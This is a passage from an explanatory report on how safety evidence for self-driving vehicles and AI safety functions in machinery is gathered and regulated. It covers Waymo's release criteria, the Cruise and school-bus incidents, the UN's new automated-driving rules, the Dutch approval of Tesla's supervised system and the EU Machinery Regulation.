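A new city creates a similar problem even if the software stays the same. If the company can show that the new streets are at most twice as dangerous for its cars, the limit doubles to 0.52. If it can't, the distance already driven gives no limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence should count when an assessor is fairly sure that the new conditions are no worse. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the share of adverse situations falls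 from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, but 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios still replace only about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

The same argument would not work for a move from summer to winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software for later work, but a company entering a new city will often have changed its software too.

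### Safety performance indicators

Collisions are too rare to give early warning that a claim in the assurance case no longer holds. Developers therefore also track safety performance indicators, which are quantities measured in operation to test such claims. Bishop and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as near misses and handovers to a human driver. Leading indicators provide more data, but their link to harm is less certain.

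An indicator is most useful when the developer links it to a particular claim and decides on the response in advance. For a driverless taxi, some indicators might be:

| Claim | Indicator | Response if it exceeds its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its ODD | Minutes driven in fog thicker than the limit | Suspend service when forecasts predict fog |
| The car detects pedestrians in time | Emergency stops for pedestrians it detected late | Reduce speed on the streets concerned |
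| The car waits for stopped school buses | Share of encounters in which it moves off too early | Avoid school routes at the start and end of the day |
| Remote staff answer the car's questions correctly | Share of answers that a second reviewer finds wrong | Require two people to agree |

Choosing the alarm level is a statistical problem. Suppose the case claims that the car wrongly passes at most one school bus in 10,000 encounters. Over 20,000 encounters, a car with exactly this violation rate would average two violations and would have six or more only 1.7% of the time, so six is a reasonable alarm level. But a car with three times the claimed rate would still have a 45% chance of staying below six. The developer can detect the problem sooner by also counting more frequent events, such as the car creeping forward while the bus is loading.

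When an indicator exceeds its limit, the developer has found a defeater for a claim and has to check every other claim that depends on it. For this reason, UL 4600 treats the safety case as a document that changes with experience, as Bishop and colleagues note. Chen and colleagues' template for self-driving vehicles has separate parts for requirements, testing and post-deployment.

### Waymo's safety case and release criteria

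Waymo has described its approach in more detail than most of its competitors. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the structure of the company's safety case, whose top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Below that claim, Waymo considers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, from its driving behaviour, and from running the service, including remote assistance. The company checks whether the argument is logically sound, whether the evidence is reliable and covers enough, and whether staff carry out the processes as described. The paper is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper", so it explains how Waymo argues for safety but does not present the evidence.

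Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
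| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
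| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injuries, and how often new ones appear |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in operation, with the option of suspending the service |

The owner of each method reports to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can restrict a release by excluding a condition such as dense fog, introducing the software to part of the fleet first, capping the total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city whose weather is less predictable. After release, Waymo checks whether the cars perform as predicted when the release was approved. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already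 described this practice. Some expansions also need permission from outside the company. Waymo reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a changed operational design domain (ODD) on 21 November 2025.

The paper sets no targets for these criteria, so outsiders can see what Waymo assesses but not which results would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first need to agree on suitable measures. No criterion formally takes priority, and the board combines the results by judgement, so good results on some criteria could outweigh a poor result on another. However, Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who own the methods, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work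 for Waymo.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

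Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another one. Here the safe response caused the harm, because it relied on the software to recognise what the car had hit. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drives 5 million miles has a 5% to 39% chance of having one, so driving was a poor way to find this hazard. Analysts could have looked for it before release by asking what would happen if the car pulled over with someone underneath.

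California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and said this was partly because the company had not initially disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide within days and recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. Staged introduction depends on honest reports from the field because regulators need them to decide whether a company may continue. Many regulators now legally require such reports.

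### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, attributes this to a software update. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and move it on.

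Each function made sense separately, but combining them created a danger. A safety case that covers obstruction and traffic rules in separate branches can easily miss this danger unless someone also asks what the car should do when the two conflict.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known violation on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of schedule, and all 3,067 cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known violation. The gradual rollout had not revealed the fault before most of the fleet had the release. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, so its crash statistics would not have revealed the fault either.

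Returning to the previous release would have removed the behaviour sooner, but it might have brought back faults that the August release had corrected. Austin's school district asked Waymo to scale back in a different way, by keeping its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they obeyed the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

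The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that human drivers break this rule too. The August fault was in the software, but in this violation a human safeguard also failed.

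In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations, one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's had documented six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it. The number of correct stops per 1,000 encounters would be much better evidence of whether the fix works.

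### Does staging make the public test subjects?

Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, objects to the approach as a whole. In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), he examines Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's first approval framework for automated driving systems. He argues that on-road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing a product and deploying it. In his view, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about these systems and instead keeps adjusting both the rules and the technology afterwards, so the public become subjects in an experiment that keeps expanding.

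Supporters of staging can reply that neither testing before release nor simulation can establish how often the rarest failures happen, so that evidence can only come from actual use. A regulator who insisted on certainty first would never approve any driverless car, even one that might save lives.

This reply is convincing for failures that happen once in many millions of kilometres, but developers are still responsible for finding more frequent failures earlier. Hazard analysis could have identified the possibility of a pedestrian ending up under a Cruise car, and Waymo could have tested its August release against recordings of stopped school buses. The reply also doesn't answer the point about consent, because a child crossing in front of a school bus hasn't chosen to be involved with a driverless taxi in the way its passengers have.

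Eriksson's description is therefore largely accurate, but it supports setting conditions on staged approval more than abandoning it. People who bear the risk of an experiment can reasonably expect to know its limits, and to have someone other than the developer watch the results and have the power to stop the experiment. Waymo has not published its release targets, and in Austin the school district documented many of the violations itself.

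## What evidence do regulators need before approving a self-driving vehicle?

Countries regulate new vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, which the European Union and Japan use, an authority examines a model before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator checks them afterwards. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for complete vehicles and components.

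Most vehicle approvals rest on fixed tests. For example, a laboratory can measure a lorry's stopping distance and compare it with a limit. No list of tests could cover everything a self-driving car will encounter, so regulators increasingly ask for a safety case and examine the organisation that wrote it as well as the vehicle.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task within a defined set of conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). The rules cover cars that let the driver look away in some conditions but may ask them to take over. They exclude systems that only assist a driver.

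The forum adopted the same requirements twice, because its members belong to two treaties with different legal effects. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports the votes, and Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, compares the treaties:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
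| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Vote on 24 June | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type-approval authority | An assessor that each country designates |
| Effect of approval in one country | Other countries that apply the regulation accept it | None elsewhere |
| Legal force | Binding on countries that apply it | A template for national rules |

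Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of it on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

The vote established GTR 26, but the regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start this process for all or part of the text. A party that finds it cannot adopt the GTR must explain why in writing.

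### What the manufacturer has to show

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reports than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs is an online register of documents on vehicle rules.

A safety management system is the set of audited processes a company uses to manage safety throughout a product's life. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority verifies that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the risks of its work, its organisational structure, its commitment to safety and how it involves staff. The authority can check most of this from documents, but a company with an excellent policy can still build an unsafe car.

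One drafting proposal would make the check easier to pass. Under the earlier text, companies were expected to develop competence actively "through structured training", but under the proposal they would only need to have training plans and keep them up to date. It also drops the word "effective" from a passage on communication channels. Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism of military safety audits, in which auditors checked the process instead of the content.

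The rules also require a documented safety case, whose main claim is that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The GTR sets no single numerical limit for this, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

The draft guidance treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it and allow for national differences. They can, for example, compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another.

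The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the reference driver brakes at 7 m/s² after a reaction delay. The speed at which this driver would hit the pedestrian depends on the assumed delay:

| Reaction delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | About 11 km/h |
| 0.75 seconds | About 28 km/h |
| 1 second | About 37 km/h |

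An ADS that hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h does better than two of these drivers and much worse than the third. A manufacturer that picks the delay after seeing its own results could pass almost any system, so an authority should ask when and why the manufacturer chose that delay.

Crash statistics avoid this problem but, as with Waymo's benchmark, they describe average drivers rather than careful ones. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should select and interpret such data appropriately, and the authority has to judge whether they have.

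### Tests before approval and reports afterwards

Manufacturers have to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. The test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

According to Sidley, authorities may also check the results themselves by requiring demonstrations, audits or further tests. These tests can expose a false claim, but by the 3/p rule, even a hundred successful track tests show only that the car fails in fewer than about 3% of situations like those tested.

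After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the manufacturer's duties to report critical and significant occurrences. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety-relevant data. Under the draft guidance, people must be able to retrieve these data through an interface that follows a public standard, so investigators don't have to depend on the manufacturer's own tools.

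Regulators are still working out which measurements would give the earliest warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test of safety performance indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which the European Commission presented in October 2026. The distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision had 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time.

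That result is useful, but crashes are so rare that most alarms based on either indicator would still go off during normal driving. The recordings also come from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. An automated driving system may follow other cars at a safe distance and then fail in ways people rarely do.

### What can an authority refuse?

An authority can refuse approval if the safety case doesn't convince it. Because the rules contain few numerical limits, a refusal will often be a matter of judgement, and the text of the rules may not always support it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement. A manufacturer could use either gap to contest a refusal.

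Other countries have much less freedom to refuse a vehicle that one country's authority has approved. A country can tell the UN that it will not apply Regulation No. 185 at all, but if it does apply the regulation, it must accept other countries' approvals without repeating the assessment.

In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive approvals granted elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the UK representative replied that the rules apply only to the authority granting the approval. This is reasonable because only that authority reviews the full safety case. But manufacturers can usually choose where to apply, so one lenient or inexperienced authority could affect roads in many countries.

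### What the guidance document leaves open

Much of the practical detail is in a separate guidance and interpretation document dated 13 November 2026. It covers how to describe the ODD, structure the safety case and judge a simulator's credibility, as well as what evidence to provide and which events to report. An earlier draft, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, was meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so an authority can use the guidance only to interpret existing requirements.

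The forum considered the document in November as an informal paper. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the document's possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. Some countries had wanted to finish it sooner, but others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The first applicants may therefore have to prepare safety cases using guidance that could still change.

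Regulators have also begun a second phase of work on the rules themselves. Several of the open questions concern failures that have already happened or are easy to foresee:

- Remote support: the UK wants agreed definitions first, and then possibly new requirements for vehicles whose expected remote help does not arrive. In the Austin school-bus violation of January 2026, help did arrive, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.
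- Handover to the driver: the existing text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, have proposed that the ADS reduce its control gradually and take it back if the driver isn't controlling the car safely.
- Failures across a fleet: the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
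- Separate approval of the driving system: a supplier could have one ADS assessed for use in several manufacturers' cars. This would avoid repeated audits, but it could leave unclear who is legally responsible.

Japan has also asked how the rules should treat systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task.

### How do the EU, China, the US and Great Britain differ?

| Place | Approval before use | Comparison driver | Position in December 2026 |
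|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type approval | A manually driven vehicle in comparable service | Regulation 2022/1426 in force, with amendments |
| China | Compliance with a mandatory national standard | A qualified and attentive driver | Standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| United States | No federal approval, though states such as California require permits | No federal benchmark | Voluntary guidance in preparation |
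| Great Britain | Type approval, then authorisation as self-driving | A careful and competent driver | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules still to complete |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally covered fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or travel between fixed points on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in predefined facilities. The manufacturer must document its safety management system, choice of traffic scenarios and test results, and then report data from vehicles in service. Member states can still regulate where and how approved vehicles operate.

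The regulation defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This may be less demanding than the UN benchmark. Suppose human-driven taxis in a city average ten injury crashes per 10 million km, but careful drivers have six. An ADS with eight would meet a benchmark based on the average but not one based on careful drivers.

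The EU also found that authorities needed more detail than the regulation gave them. The European Commission (2025) published a first interpretation document in early 2024, an addendum on safety management and remote operation a year later, and later a second addendum on authorities' own tests and the ODD. Eriksson, who objects to staged approval, sees such continual adjustment as part of an experiment on the public. The EU's experience also shows why the timing of the UN guidance matters.

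China announced its standard in August 2026. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that it covers cars that may ask a driver to take over (Level 3) and cars that need no driver in designated environments (Level 4). A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver can take over, and must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

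In the United States, a company does not need to submit a safety case to NHTSA before putting a self-driving vehicle on the road. NHTSA consulted the public on the draft global technical regulation (GTR) for 30 days from January 2026. It asked whether the tests were feasible and beneficial, whether the text conflicted with US standards, and how the GTR would affect innovation. The US voted for the GTR in June but has not yet made it a federal rule.

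NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation, due to run for a year, and listed 15 possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. For now, NHTSA relies mainly on investigations and recalls after a problem appears, as it did with Waymo and school buses.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second decision, authorisation, to type approval. A UK government policy paper from before the Act describes how an authorisation authority would assess each automated feature and specify which ones count as self-driving. The Act makes an authorised company legally responsible for how the vehicle drives. The safety principles under the Act must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. In 2025, the government planned to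 have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a study for the UK's Department for Transport, proposed that companies submit a safety case report instead of following one prescribed method. In the safety case report, a company would describe the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the company's management system. The company would also have to argue that this evidence is complete enough to support its claims.

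### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

On 10 April 2026 RDW gave a provisional type approval to Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Despite its name, this is a driver assistance system, and the driver remains responsible throughout. Regulation No. 185 would not cover it, but the case is useful for seeing how an authority judges a large learned component when the usual rules don't fit.

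Those rules are in UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain why systems built around one large model may not meet all of them. Such a model turns sensor data directly into control signals, so developers sometimes cannot hold it to specific limits. Repeating a test may also give a different result.

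Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 allows approval of new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility, show that its system is at least as safe as those rules require, and provide test results to prove it. The approval at first applies only in the country that grants it. Ford used this route for its hands-free motorway system.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary discussion on 16 June 2026, describes the evidence. RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months and carried out over 1,000 test runs. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe, and compared Teslas using the system with recent models without it. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

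Most of the 1.8 million km must have come from Tesla's vehicles, because covering that distance in 3,000 hours would take an average speed of 600 km/h. Even with no crashes, 1.8 million km would show only, at 95% confidence, that the crash rate was below one per 600,000 km. The comparison with other Teslas could reveal differences in more frequent events, such as hard braking, but RDW has not published its results. Test drivers may also have been more attentive than ordinary owners.

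RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". How much this proves depends on what counts as relevant. The record is encouraging if that includes every crash that set off an airbag, because Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in US cities implies about one such crash per million kilometres. But if only deaths count, the record is only weak evidence of safety, because cars with the average US fatality rate would have about an 85% chance of covering that distance without one.

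As with the attendants on driverless forklifts, the number of times drivers had to intervene would be more informative about the system itself.

### ETSC's objection and RDW's reply

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC challenges RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes roads safer. It cites US research that found no convincing evidence that driver assistance prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention do. The table lists ETSC's main questions alongside RDW's public statements from April and June.

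| ETSC's question | RDW's public answer |
|---|---|
| Does the system add to the safety of features that EU law already requires? | RDW compared it with recent Teslas that meet EU safety rules, but gives no results |
| How reliably does the car detect an inattentive driver, or one holding a phone? | Sensors check the driver's eyes and whether their hands are available, but RDW gives no error rates |
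| Did RDW test it in other EU countries, and at night? | Tests covered many road types and extreme weather, but RDW names no countries and does not mention night driving |
| How did RDW deal with US investigations into missed red lights and poor visibility? | European and US software versions are not directly comparable |
| How did RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | Driver monitoring is continuous and strict, but RDW gives no long-term results |
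| How does RDW monitor the system now? | Tesla reports monthly instead of yearly |

RDW also changed its main safety claim. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe". The second wording is closer to what Article 39 requires, but it doesn't address ETSC's question about benefits beyond mandatory safety features.

RDW withholds details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. Commercial secrecy may justify withholding software designs or raw data, but it is a weaker reason to withhold error rates for driver monitoring. The 43 recordings show that ETSC's question about misuse is a practical one, though they do not show how often drivers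 fall asleep or that the European version has the same weakness.

### The decision at EU level

ETSC objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could extend a single national approval to the whole EU. The committee needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and has not yet voted. Loupia reported in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026) that the October meeting had set aside 25 minutes for further discussion and that concerns about speeding were among the unresolved issues.

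Countries can also accept the Dutch approval individually. By late November nearly a dozen had done so, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and Italy was the largest of them to begin a rollout. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), announced in June that it was making its own assessment, particularly of how the system performs in Finnish conditions. Evidence from Dutch roads may not show how well the system drives in a Finnish winter.

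The committee postponed its 1 December meeting to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) lists 15 December as a possible date for the vote on the system, which Tesla now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving".

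## What evidence is needed for AI in machinery, rail and process plant?

An authority examines a new car model before anyone in Europe may sell it. For most factory machines, nobody outside the company has to. The manufacturer assesses the machine, declares that it meets EU safety law and attaches the CE mark. Who else checks the evidence depends on the equipment:

| Equipment in the EU | Who decides that it may be used |
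|---|---|
| Most machinery | The manufacturer alone |
| Machinery with certain learned safety functions | The manufacturer, after a third-party assessment |
| Trains | A railway authority |
| Large chemical plants | The operator, who must send a safety report to an authority |
| Nuclear plants | A licensing authority |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It divides machinery into three groups. Products in one group need assessment by a notified body, an assessor authorised by a member state. Products in a second group need this only if the manufacturer does not fully follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply.

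| Group | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle lifts; safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B | Metal presses; devices that detect people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Not listed | Most other machinery | The manufacturer |

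For products in Part A, manufacturers can choose whether the notified body examines a sample design, their quality system or each individual machine. In each case, the manufacturer signs the declaration and remains responsible for the product.

In the preamble, the European Union explains that learned safety functions belong in Part A because they depend on data, are hard to inspect, act autonomously and are often connected to other systems, which could make accidents more likely and more severe. The rule covers learned functions that a manufacturer builds into its own machine as well as components sold separately. For a built-in function, the notified body assesses only that function.

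### Does a network that has stopped learning count?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Its preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. Most developers train a network and freeze its parameters before installing it, so it does not change in service. Such a network meets the first condition, but it may not meet the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour by hand.

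Intertek (2025), a testing company, concludes that most frozen networks count as self-evolving because their behaviour evolved during training. This reading would benefit Intertek, which sells assessments, but there is a good argument for it. TR 5469 requires training to end before an AI system with any effect on a safety function enters service. If "self-evolving" meant only learning in service, the strictest procedure would apply mainly to systems that developers should not build. The argument against Intertek's reading is that a frozen network does not evolve in the ordinary sense.

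The choice matters most for functions built into a machine. Part B lists devices that detect people, but only as products sold separately. Under the narrow reading, a company that built a person detector that no longer learns into its own unlisted vehicle could assess it without outside help. If the company sold the same detector separately, it would need a notified body until harmonised standards covered the AI.

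The European Commission is writing a legally non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editorial group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026. The Commission's machinery expert group approved four other chapters in November. Manufacturers may therefore have to decide how to interpret the rules on AI safety functions before the guidance on them is final, and involving a notified body is the safer choice.

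### What the manufacturer has to show

The Machinery Regulation sets several requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data are kept for one year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

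For machinery in general, the manufacturer must also set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If a factory owner retrained a person detector on local images, for example, the machine would have to block the new version unless someone had established that it was safe.

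Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby. A remote supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but the machine must perform its safety functions itself. This division of work between supervisor and machine is stricter than the one that led to Waymo's school-bus violation in Austin.

If sensor data control safety-related operations, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed and tested the system. The regulation does not require an assurance case, which would explain why this evidence shows that the machine is safe enough. A manufacturer could therefore describe its training images and test results without giving that explanation.

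Harmonised standards will not fill this gap soon. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts were reviewing about 670 existing standards against the new regulation. The Commission will restrict the recognition of standards that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer that follows an older standard may therefore have to justify its learned component separately.

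### How the AI Act applies

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system can be high-risk because it has a listed use, such as acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU law covers and that needs third-party assessment.

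In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's dates and its treatment of machinery. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle avoid two separate assessments of the same component, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

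| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses on the list |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components in other products, such as lifts and pressure equipment; the latest date for the equivalent machinery requirements |

The European Parliament described the postponement as a way to have standards and support ready before the duties apply. As a result, the Machinery Regulation may apply for about a year and a half without the additional AI requirements. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act once these are available.

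The dispute over frozen networks also affects these new requirements. If a frozen network is not self-evolving and its machine is not otherwise listed, the machine needs no third-party assessment. The network would then not be high-risk under the AI Act's product rule, and the additional machinery requirements would not apply either.

The amendments also clarify that AI used only to improve performance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Suppose a learned program chooses a factory vehicle's route, while a conventional scanner stops the vehicle before it can hit anyone. If the scanner works whatever the route program does, the company has a good argument that the program is not a safety component. The company still needs evidence that the two are independent.

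Member states may now also allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, trains and other products covered by sector rules. The developer and the authority must first agree on a test plan. This gives countries that allow such tests a legal basis for introducing AI in stages, but leaves them to decide much of the detail.

### A guided vehicle that has to read people's intentions

Automated guided vehicles carry materials around factories without a driver. A conventional vehicle slows or stops when its sensors detect something in the way. A forklift driver also watches people's movements, eye contact and hand signals to judge whether they will give way. Suppose a company wants its vehicle to do the same, so that it need not slow down for everyone nearby.

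The dangerous error is to conclude that someone is giving way when they are not. A safety case for this function can use two kinds of risk acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding when a risk is low enough. One sets a fixed limit on the error rate. The other requires the company to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), by taking every further safety measure whose cost is reasonable for the benefit.

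The company needs to show both that the detector meets the limit on mistakes and that it is as good as current technology allows. The best available detector might still make too many mistakes, and one that meets the limit might still have a dangerous weakness that the company could fix cheaply.

| | Fixed limit | ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle wrongly concludes that someone is giving way in at most one of N cases | Further reductions in risk would cost unreasonably much |
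| Evidence before use | Tests on representative data that the developers never used | Records of the methods tried, their cost and how much each improved the detector |
| Evidence in use | Checks that the factory still matches the tested conditions | New data used to improve the detector, and a safe response when it is uncertain |
| Main gap | Little basis for choosing N | Little evidence on which methods work best |

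To set N, the company could compare the extra deaths a machine may cause with everyday risks, but this leads to very strict limits. It could compare the vehicle with an existing machine, but no established machine does the same job. It could also require the vehicle to cause fewer accidents than human drivers do.

Suppose forklift drivers misjudge a person who is not giving way once in 2,000 encounters, and the company adopts this as its limit. At 95% confidence, it would need about 6,000 independent encounters without an error. If it wanted only a one in 10,000 chance of passing a detector that is exactly at the limit, it would need about 18,400:

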